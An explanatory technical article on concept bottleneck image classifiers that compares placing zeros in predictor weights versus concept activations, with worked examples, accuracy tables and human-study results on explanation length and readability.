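# Sparsity in concept bottleneck models: sparse concept activations or sparse predictor weights

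## How a concept bottleneck model predicts, and where zeros can be placed

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of concepts people have words for, such as "bone spur" or "red head", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can therefore look at the scores to see why the model made its prediction. This works well with ten concepts but hardly at all with several thousand, so researchers have looked for ways to force most of the numbers in the calculation to zero. They can do this either in the weights that link concepts to classes or in the concept scores themselves. The choice changes what a person has to read to understand a prediction, even in a model small enough to compute by hand.

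### From input to class

Classifiers that base their predictions on human-specified concepts existed by 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of a neural network to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. The resulting model is f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction.

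They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the model grades the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identifies the species of a bird in a photograph, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with human attribute labels. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 per cent of test images, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network, and on the x-rays it did slightly better than the ordinary network. Because f receives only the scores, a person can change the prediction by correcting a score. For example, a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that score and see how the prediction changes.

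For the x-rays, f was a small neural network. For the birds it was a single linear layer, and that is the version most later work has kept, since a linear layer is about the simplest thing a person can read. The score of class k is

$$s_k = \sum_{j} W_{kj}\, c_j + b_k$$

where c_j is the activation of concept j (the score the model gives that concept for this input), W_kj is the weight of concept j for class k, and b_k is a bias, a constant that belongs to the class. The matrix W therefore has one row per class and one column per concept. A function called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this form for a method that adds a concept layer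 to an already trained network, and so does *Show and Tell* (2025), a model that also locates each concept in the image.

The product W_kj × c_j is the contribution of concept j to class k. Concepts don't interact, so the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the class score. They don't explain the activations, which come from a neural network as opaque as any other. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) first standardises each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. A negative activation then means the concept is weaker in this image than average, which can also count as evidence. The model recognises one photograph as a red-headed woodpecker mainly because of "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also adds to the score.

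### Why the lists of concepts grew

Koh and colleagues trained their model to predict concept activations using human labels of which concepts each training image showed. Such labels are expensive and often noisy. In the bird data, the researchers cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. Few datasets have concept labels, and writing them by hand for thousands of concepts would be impractical.

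CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), removed that limit. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it is trained to identify which image goes with which text. After training, the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the two match. This similarity can serve as the activation for a concept such as "long, slender neck", so adding a concept only requires writing a phrase.

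Yuksekgonul and colleagues used phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", as concepts: 206 for the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 527 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.0 per cent with 170 concepts learned from labelled examples to 60.0 per cent with the 527 concepts from text. Both the number of concepts and the source of the activations changed, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone.

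Concept sets grew larger when researchers began using language models to generate them. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for each class's important features, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. After filtering, they had 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 4,505 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) selects 50 concepts per class by default, or 10,000 for 200 bird species. Both methods query the language model separately for each class, so the number of concepts tends to grow with the number of classes.

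Longer concept lists can also improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class and averaged test accuracy over eleven datasets. With all the training data, accuracy rose from 79.0 per cent at one concept per class to 83.8 at five and 85.7 at fifty. With a single training image per class, it rose from 41.9 to 63.0 per cent. Most of the gain with full data comes by the fifth concept, but accuracy keeps rising after that, so accuracy alone gives no reason to keep the list short.

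A drawback is that a similarity score is almost never exactly zero. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) points out that every concept in the list may then contribute to every prediction. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, a dense final layer would have about 4.5 million weights, and about 4,500 concepts would contribute to each class score.

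### Information leakage

Information leakage means that concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts mean. A model that leaks can predict well even when an explanation based on the concept names is wrong.

Using few concepts does not prevent leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using just two concept scores, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer to both is "no" for every image, so the concepts are useless for the task and accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it reached 69 per cent. The scores were graded rather than yes or no, so they reflected how far each image lay from the concept's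 boundary, which reveals something about what the image looks like. The model made its final prediction from the scores with a small neural network, and a linear layer might have extracted less. Still, the explanation was misleading even though it contained only two concepts.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, tracing learned concepts back to the input and finding that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) formalizes the definition of leakage. A concept's score leaks information about the task when it has more mutual information with the class than the concept's true label does, where mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. He also argues that some leakage is benign,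 because real concept lists nearly always lack something the task needs, and a model that can't pass extra information through its scores then loses accuracy. That seems right about accuracy, but it doesn't help a reader who wants each score to represent only the concept it is named after.

### Counting zeros and producing them

The L0 count of a list of numbers is how many of them are not zero. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For the activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the L0 count is 6 and the L1 norm is 2.2.

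The L0 count is what a reader cares about, but ordinary training cannot lower it directly. Moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count where it was, so the count gives the training procedure no direction to go in. The L1 norm does fall with every such step, and researchers therefore add it to the training loss as a penalty. Its pull on a weight is equally strong whether the weight is large or small, and a weight that does little for accuracy goes all the way to zero. A penalty on squared weights, known as L2, pulls ever more weakly as a weight shrinks and tends to leave many small weights behind. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mix the two in what statisticians call an elastic net,

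$$\alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha) \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where α sets the share of L1. *Show and Tell* and Oikarinen and colleagues use close variants. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights remained non-zero, or about 35 per class. That average goes by the name of NEC, the number of effective concepts.

The same penalty can be applied to activations, but a model can reduce it without making fewer concepts active. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a concept model for text, includes a loss equal to the average absolute activation over all inputs and concepts. If a model halves every activation and doubles every weight, this loss drops by half, but the class scores and the number of active concepts stay the same. The paper adds a second loss that doesn't change when every activation is halved. This loss converts the activations of each input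 into shares of their total and penalises the entropy of those shares, which is high when many concepts have similar shares and low when a few concepts dominate.

A more direct way to zero activations is to put a gate in front of the final layer. For each input, the gate multiplies every activation by 1 or 0. Panousis and colleagues train a gate that decides from the image which concepts to let through. A cruder rule keeps the K largest activations and drops the rest. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this rule to the dense activations of the label-free model to make the comparison fair. The number of concepts counted as active then depends on how small an activation must be to count as zero. In some papers "sparsity" means the share of concepts still active, and in others the share switched off, so a clearer measure is the retained share, the percentage of concepts still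 active for an input.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) sort existing methods by whether they put zeros in the concept scores, in the matrix that links concepts to classes, or in both. They place Yang and colleagues' model in the second group, but it fits there only loosely. It passes its weights through a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so its matrix is dense in the strict L0 sense.

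### Six concepts and three classes

The example model has three classes (A, B and C), six concepts and no biases. The input has the activations above (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1).

In the first case, the zeros are in the weights. Each class keeps two weights of 1, on concepts of its own: A on concepts 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, and C on 5 and 6. The class scores are 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for A, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for B and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for C. Softmax gives A a probability of 68 per cent. Each class score uses only two concepts, but all six affect A's probability because softmax divides by a sum over all the classes. If the activation of concept 5 rises from 0.2 to 1.2, the probability of A falls to 53 per cent, even though concept 5 has zero weight for A. Explaining why A's probability is only 68 per cent therefore requires looking at every concept in the model.

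The zeros can instead go in the activations. A gate keeps the two largest, 0.9 and 0.8, and sets the rest to zero, while W is dense, with all 18 weights nonzero. Each of the two remaining concepts has a weight for each class, so there are six products to read. If concept 1 has weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for A, B and C, and concept 2 has weights 1, −0.25 and 0.5, the scores are 1.7, 0.25 and 0.625, and A gets 63 per cent. Only two concepts affect the prediction, but each changes the scores of all three classes. Concept 2, for example, raises A's score, raises C's by half as much and lowers B's.

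When both the concept activations and the weights are sparse, the only nonzero products are those of concepts 1 and 2 with their weights for A. The scores for A, B and C are 1.7, 0 and 0, which gives A a probability of 73 per cent. This is higher than the 68 per cent with sparse weights alone because the gate removes the weak evidence for B and C.

| Where the zeros are | Non-zero weights | Active concepts for this input | Non-zero products |
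|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| In the weights | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In the activations | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| In both | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The two middle rows have the same number of products but are different kinds of explanation. In one, the six products are spread over six concepts, two for each class. In the other, all six fall on two concepts, three products per concept. A measure that counted only products would rate the two rows equally readable. Sparse weights limit the number of concepts behind each class but not the total across all classes. To address this, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) keeps the sparse weights and adds a gate that depends on the input.

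### A class rule or a short list

A second input to the same model has activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. With sparse weights, the explanation of class A still depends on concepts 1 and 2. A person can write that rule down before the model processes any images, and can object to it if it looks wrong. With sparse activations, the explanation changes from concepts 1 and 2 to concepts 3 and 6, and it shows only what mattered for this image.

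Oikarinen and colleagues explain both their model's class rules and its individual decisions. For the class rules, they draw the final-layer weights of similar classes side by side, showing that "citrus fruit" contributes to both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours contribute only to "orange", and yellow colours and limes only to "lemon". For an individual decision, they chart the largest contributions. The two kinds of explanation also lead to different repairs. In one image the model had wrongly predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and setting the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 changed the prediction for that image to the correct answer, "strainer". Editing the final layer's weights can change many predictions, because each weight applies to every image the model classifies. When they edited ten of these weights, they corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and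 made 17 correct ones wrong.

Panousis and colleagues argue that the class rule is too rigid, because a model that applies one pattern to every image of a class may leave out something important in a particular image. With their gate, they found concepts that were active for only one, two or three images in a class. They expect that an L1 penalty on the weights would have removed these concepts, which is plausible, but they did not run that comparison. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) makes a related criticism of having to choose a sparsity level by hand for each application, and also infers which concepts are present in each example.

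When a gate can select different concepts for every image, no short rule describes the whole class. To find out which concepts their model used for the Horned Grebe, Panousis and colleagues had to add up the active concepts over all the images of that bird.

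## Why a prediction that uses many concepts is hard to read

Setting concept activations or predictor weights to zero helps a reader only if people understand short explanations better than long ones. Few researchers have tested this, and their experiments partly support it. With shorter explanations, people work faster and can sometimes predict a model's output better, but they don't become noticeably better at catching its mistakes.

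### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of places such as homes and shops, each with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see. Below the list were four unnamed scene classes, each with a linear formula over the concepts and a score that updated with every tick. Participants then guessed which class an image classifier had predicted. A separate group saw ten example photographs per class instead of concepts.

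The researchers fitted the formulas to the predictions of an ordinary network, not a CBM, but the formulas have the same form as a CBM's final layer. The researchers kept only photographs for which the formulas and the network predicted the same class, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would see that class score highest.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
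|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | n/a |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last row is based on the class that scored highest given the concepts the participant ticked. The values in this row hardly change with the length of the list, even though participants given 32 concepts missed far more of the concepts in the photograph, possibly because each missed concept matters less in a longer formula.

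The researchers then showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's prediction, and asked which they preferred. Longer explanations matched more often, but only 6 per cent of participants chose 64 concepts, while 28 per cent chose 8, 33 per cent chose 16 and 21 per cent chose 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations under 32 concepts.

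That limit is based on time, recognition and preference. Accuracy was flat, differing by 1.2 percentage points between 8 and 32 concepts, with standard deviations above 20. Nobody did the ticking task with more than 32 concepts, and those who had 32 saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set took too long. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers say that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) nevertheless cites the study for the claim that people are most accurate with 8 concepts, and reports that most of its own explanations are no longer than that.

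A CBM marks which concepts are present, so its reader doesn't have to do most of this work. The recognition figures still matter for a reader who wants to check the activations. With 32 concepts, people missed more than 40% of those present.

### Two features against eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger set of experiments that varied the number of features in a linear model. The researchers asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others did not. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so that only the presentation differed.

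In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. This is the clearest evidence that a long list of weights can be worse than none, though the researchers compared eight weights with none only after seeing the data.

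However, people who could see the model's weights corrected a large overestimate less than people who could not. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. It therefore valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, an odd layout, at about $1.5 million, which is far too much. The number of features had no strong effect on how much people corrected the estimate.

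A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, which used only two-feature models, the harm returned unless a message warned participants that the layout was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, which would mean that even two weights were enough to distract them.

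### Later experiments

More recent work has not found a simple relation between length and understanding. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted a model's judgements of wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some saw a linear model with three non-zero weights, some saw one with six, and others saw decision trees of two sizes or a mixture of both forms. Size had no significant effect. However, the study guaranteed only 20 people per condition, so it could have missed a modest effect, and even the larger linear model had only six weights.

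In the same study, people who had learned from weights predicted about as well when the weights were hidden as when they were on screen. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easy to internalise. If they are right, this favours sparse weights over sparse activations, because a reader can learn a class rule once and reuse it. But the result would be the same if the weights had helped nobody, and the study had no group without explanations to rule that out.

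A 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that experiments in this field treat four variables as low complexity and twelve as high, and that people rely more on the AI as the number of variables grows. No experiment described here used anywhere near the 4,505 concepts in the label-free model's ImageNet list, so calling such a list unreadable is an extrapolation, although a fairly safe one.

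### The "others" bar

Thousands of contributions are too many to list, so the usual solution is a bar chart of the largest few, often with one more bar, "others", for the sum of the rest. This works if the rest is small, but the rest is often too large to ignore.

Ramaswamy and colleagues print one formula in full, for the class "bedroom", with 37 concepts. The largest weight is 4.2, for "bed". The five largest weights sum to 9.3 in absolute value and the other 32 sum to 13.9, though none of the 32 exceeds 0.9. If a photograph contained all the concepts with these 32 weights, the positive weights would add 5.0 to the score and the negative weights would subtract 8.9, but the "others" bar would show only the net effect, −3.9.

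A small model shows how this can reverse a decision. It has two classes, "bedroom" and "living room", and 45 concepts. The contributions for one photograph are as follows.

| Concept | Contribution to "bedroom" | Contribution to "living room" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 1.6 | 0.2 | +1.4 |
| pillow | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| blind | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| lamp | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| wardrobe | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
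| **Top five together** | **4.3** | **1.3** | **+3.0** |
| 40 others, each | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.1 |
| **40 others together** | **0.8** | **4.8** | **−4.0** |
| **Class score** | **5.1** | **6.1** | **−1.0** |

With only the top five concepts, softmax would give "bedroom" a probability of 95 per cent. With all 45, the model predicts "living room" at 73 per cent. The five concepts in the table are also the five largest contributions to "living room", so a chart explaining the prediction would list "pillow", "blind" and "lamp" as the main reasons. But the model actually predicts "living room" because the other forty concepts each favour it by a tenth of a point, which is too little for any one of them to be worth including in the chart.

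The concepts omitted from a top-five chart can't reverse the lead it shows if that lead is larger than the sum of their absolute differences between the two classes. Here the lead is 3.0 and the omitted differences sum to 4.0, so the chart alone can't rule out a reversal. Readers can't make this check from the chart, because the "others" bar shows only a net sum for one class, not each omitted concept's difference between the two classes.

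The length of the chart is also a poor guide to the size of the model behind it. *ConSim* (2025) uses a language model in place of human readers to test explanations with between 3 and 500 concepts. The best number was often very high, which the paper attributes to displaying only the most important concepts.

### Concepts that overlap

The bars in the chart can mislead when concepts tend to occur together. Suppose "bed" and "pillow" have the same activation in every image. Then only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all give the same score for the class "bedroom", but a reader would conclude from the first pair that pillows don't matter, from the second that beds and pillows matter equally, and from the third that pillows count against a bedroom.

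Penalizing the weights narrows the choice but doesn't make it meaningful. The L1 norms of the three pairs are 2, 2 and 8, so an L1 penalty rules out the third pair but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The sums of squares are 4, 2 and 34, so an L2 penalty favours the even split. In real data two concepts never match perfectly, and an L1 penalty tends to keep whichever is slightly more useful in the training sample, which could be the other one in a different sample. The drawback of an even split is that if ten near-synonyms share a contribution of 2.0, each gets 0.2, and all ten may fall into "others".

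The eight-feature apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think participants may have taken this for a mistake.

An explanation also depends on the data used to fit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two different sets of labelled photographs. For "bedroom", the top five concepts were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind with the first set, and bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes with the second. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts only with the second set, in which 12 per cent of photographs contain a dog, compared with 0.5 per cent in the first.

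### Concepts that are absent

Of the 37 weights in the bedroom formula, 23 are negative, including those for "sofa", "television" and "chair", so most of the rule is about what a bedroom lacks. The way the model codes absence determines whether the explanation of a single photograph includes a missing object as evidence.

Ramaswamy and colleagues taught their participants the method with a formula for "golf course":

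$$2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

Each concept counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. The missing building contributes nothing, so the explanation has two concepts and a constant.

Suppose that buildings appear in 40 per cent of the training photographs, and that the model subtracts this average from the activation, as the label-free model does when it standardises. A missing building then has an activation of −0.4 and contributes −1.94 × −0.4 = +0.78. The constant drops by the same 0.78, so the score is still 8.17, but the explanation gains a third reason, "not building". Dividing by the standard deviation as well does not change this contribution, because the weight is multiplied by the same number. Subtracting the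 average from every concept's activation adds "not wall" and "not road" as reasons for a golf course, and a missing person as a reason against one.

A missing concept can be a useful reason for a prediction, as when a birdwatcher tells two species apart by a marking that one of them lacks. But an image lacks nearly everything on a list of several thousand concepts, and a dense final layer gives each missing concept a contribution to the prediction. A person can check "a red head" by looking at the head, but has to search the whole photograph to check "not building". The word "not" can also be too strong, since the concept may only be weaker than average.

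### Short and wrong

A shorter explanation may be easy to read but false. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) notes the worry that a very sparse model oversimplifies a complicated problem. Cutting a dense model's explanation down to five bars can misstate the decision, as in the living-room example. A model trained to use only five concepts avoids this error because the five bars show every concept it uses, but the concepts' names may still be wrong.

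Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one method's explanation of "bathroom", which uses only five concepts: toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. They measured how well a classifier could learn "bathroom" and each concept, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, "toilet" 39.9 and the other four between 9.6 and 18.8. A network that recognises bathrooms better than any of these fittings is probably not using the fittings to recognise them. A CBM does predict the class from concept scores, so a similar gap there would suggest leakage instead.

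Readers may not notice when an explanation is partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph. The highlighting overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the part that decided the outcome. People predicted worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, while the result for 85 was inconclusive. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted only when the highlighting was fully correct. The study used graphs rather than concepts, and the participants had no outside knowledge to rely on. But concise explanations can be persuasive in other settings too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people unsure how to solve a problem were most likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when it came with a short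 summary of its reasoning.

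## Sparse weights: the Label-free Concept Bottleneck Model

Most CBMs with sparse weights fit their final layer with a method that Wong, Santurkar and Mądry developed for ordinary classifiers in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021). Oikarinen and colleagues then applied it to thousands of named concepts in their label-free model. Each class gets a fixed list of about thirty concepts, which a person can read and change before the model processes a new image.

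### Fitting a sparse layer

To find faults in trained networks, Wong and colleagues replaced only the final linear layer with a sparse one. In a ResNet-50, a common image network, that layer receives 2,048 features. These features aren't trained to match concepts, so a person has to work out what each one responds to.

The new layer minimises the prediction error plus an elastic net penalty:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(Wc_i + b,\ y_i) + \lambda\left[\alpha \lVert W \rVert_1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert_2^2\right]$$

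Here c_i contains the standardised features of training image i, y_i is its class, and L is the error on that image. The penalty's strength is λ, and α is the share of L1, as before. Usually α is 0.99, so the penalty is almost entirely L1, with a small L2 term that makes the solution unique.

Standard training software handles the L1 penalty badly, because the penalty has a kink at zero. GLM-SAGA, the solver that Wong and colleagues wrote, deals with the kink separately. It first takes a gradient step on the prediction error alone, using a small batch of images. To make this step less noisy, it stores the most recent error for every training image and uses the stored errors as a correction. It then applies soft-thresholding to each weight w:

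$$w \leftarrow \frac{\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w| - t,\ 0)}{1+u}, \qquad t = \gamma\lambda\alpha, \quad u = \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$$

where γ is the size of the gradient step. With a threshold t of 0.05, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.20 becomes 0.15. The division comes from the L2 part and hardly matters here, since u is about 0.0005 when α is 0.99. A weight at zero stays there unless a gradient step moves it by more than t, so a feature gets a weight only if it reduces the error fast enough.

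The solver repeats this for 100 values of λ. It begins with a λ so large that every weight is zero and lowers it to a thousandth of that value, starting each run from the previous solution. This produces a path of models from empty to nearly dense, and the user picks one. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest model whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best on validation data. Computing the path took about six hours for ImageNet and 33 minutes for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, for which the standard solver took nearly 13 hours on an ordinary processor.

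On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.0 per cent with the dense layer to 72.2 with the sparse layer, which used only 20 to 30 features per class. Wong and colleagues then kept only the ten largest weights per class in each layer. Accuracy fell to 69.8 per cent with the sparse layer and 58.5 with the dense one. When they instead removed those ten weights and kept the rest, accuracy was 10.8 per cent with the sparse layer and 55.2 with the dense one. A list of the ten largest weights is therefore a fair summary of the sparse layer but leaves out much of what the dense one uses.

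They also tested this with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Annotators saw visualisations of five randomly chosen features that a layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class name, and picked which of three photographs best matched the class. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Annotators were right 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3. The experiment shows that five features are a useful sample of a sparse layer but almost useless for a dense one. It doesn't show that people read short lists better, because annotators saw five features in both cases.

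### From class names to concept scores

Oikarinen and colleagues build their model in four steps. They start by asking GPT-3 for concepts, running each of their three questions twice per class because the answers vary. They then filter the list. In one run on CIFAR-10 the filters cut 177 concepts to 142:

| Filter | Concepts left | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
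| Too similar to a class name | 164 | "a cat", "truck driver" |
| Too similar to another concept | 154 | "the ocean" (the list had "the sea") |
| Too weakly present in the training images, according to CLIP | 147 | "long legs", "passengers" |
| Not learned accurately enough | 142 | "a bed", "a coffee mug" |

The filters are used to make the model's explanations more informative. They don't improve accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with them and 86.6 per cent without. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which restate the class rather than explain the prediction.

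The second step runs every training image through the backbone and, separately, through CLIP, which scores the image on each concept. The third step learns a linear projection from the backbone's features to the concept activations. To make each concept's activations follow its CLIP scores across all the images, training standardises both, cubes them, and maximises their cosine similarity. After cubing, a value 3 standard deviations above the mean becomes 27 and a value 1 standard deviation above it stays at 1, so the images that show the concept most clearly dominate the similarity. This step also applies the last filter in the table, which drops any concept whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45.

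After training, the model no longer needs CLIP, and the backbone can be any network. To check the concept names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed raters the ten images that most activated each concept in the ImageNet model. Raters agreed that the name matched the images in 76.4 per cent of ratings, compared with 65.2 per cent for features of the ordinary network that were named by an automatic method.

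The fourth step freezes everything so far and fits the final layer with GLM-SAGA. The paper sets α to 0.99 and chooses λ so that each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights. It reports that this is 0.7 to 15 per cent of all weights, depending on the number of concepts. The lower figure is consistent with ImageNet. But the main CIFAR-10 model has 128 concepts, so even 25 weights per class would be about 20 per cent, which is above the reported range.

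### What the zeros cost in accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained their model with a dense final layer, and fitted a sparse layer directly on the backbone's features, as Wong and colleagues had done. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, dense | Ordinary network, sparse | Label-free CBM, dense | Label-free CBM, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
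| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 72.0 |

The two label-free columns show the effect of sparse weights most clearly because they use the same backbone and concept-building method. Sparse weights lower accuracy by 4.6 points on Places365, 2.8 on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on ImageNet and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. They don't lower it on CUB, where the dense layer overfits.

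Without concepts, the accuracy loss from sparsity varies much more across datasets. The ordinary network loses less than 2 points on CUB and ImageNet but between 5.8 and 11.8 on the other three. The backbones for CUB and ImageNet had been trained on the same classes, so their features probably matched the classes already. On the other three datasets, the sparse CBM beats the sparse ordinary network by 3.4 to 6.8 points. A concept list written for the classes seems to give the sparsity penalty better features to select from.

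The benefit of sparse weights is clearest in the explanation for a photograph of a poodle. In the dense CBM, nearly all of the class score comes from the 4,512 concepts outside the ten largest contributors. Yet raters who saw only the names of the top five concepts found explanations from the sparse and dense versions about equally reasonable. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected a difference. They suggest that the two versions often share their top concepts, but that these often account for 60 to 70 per cent of the decision in the sparse model and only a few per cent in the dense one, which the raters could not see.

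Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fit their post-hoc CBM with an elastic net, but they divide the penalty by the number of concepts times the number of classes. The penalty then depends on the average weight, so a longer concept list doesn't automatically make it larger. Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3 per cent accuracy on CUB for the Label-free CBM, against 59.6 for the post-hoc CBM. However, they started from a network that scored 76.7 per cent, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2 for their starting network and 58.8 for their post-hoc CBM. Each CBM therefore loses 2.4 points compared with its own starting network, so the difference in accuracy between the two CBMs is little evidence that the label-free method is better.

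Later models have kept this method. *Show and Tell* uses the same solver, α and λ as the label-free model. Its sparse layer lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet, 1.9 on CUB and 2.7 on Places365. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also uses GLM-SAGA with α at 0.99. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy. It omits the penalty from its main experiments to control the number of concepts exactly, but recommends using the penalty in practice when one step of the hierarchy has many concepts.

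### Reading and editing the class rule

The main argument for sparse weights is that a person can inspect the rule for a class before anyone uses the model. Wong and colleagues did this with a toxic-comment filter that had been trained not to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the model had overcorrected and treated these words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. When they added "christianity" to toxic comments, 74.4 per cent passed as non-toxic with the sparse layer and 62.2 per cent with the original dense layer, so the sparse layer was not the only cause of the fault.

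A person who finds a fault in the weights can also correct it for every future input. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for images where the concept activations seemed right but the prediction was wrong. Their ImageNet model had labelled a hamper as a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so they chose the concept "made of rope or string", raised its weight for "hamper" and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount:

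$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta s + m}{2c}$$

where Δs is the lead of the wrong class, m is the lead they want the right class to have, and c is the concept's activation. If the wrong class leads by 1.0, the desired lead is 0.5 and the activation is 2.5, each weight has to change by 0.3.

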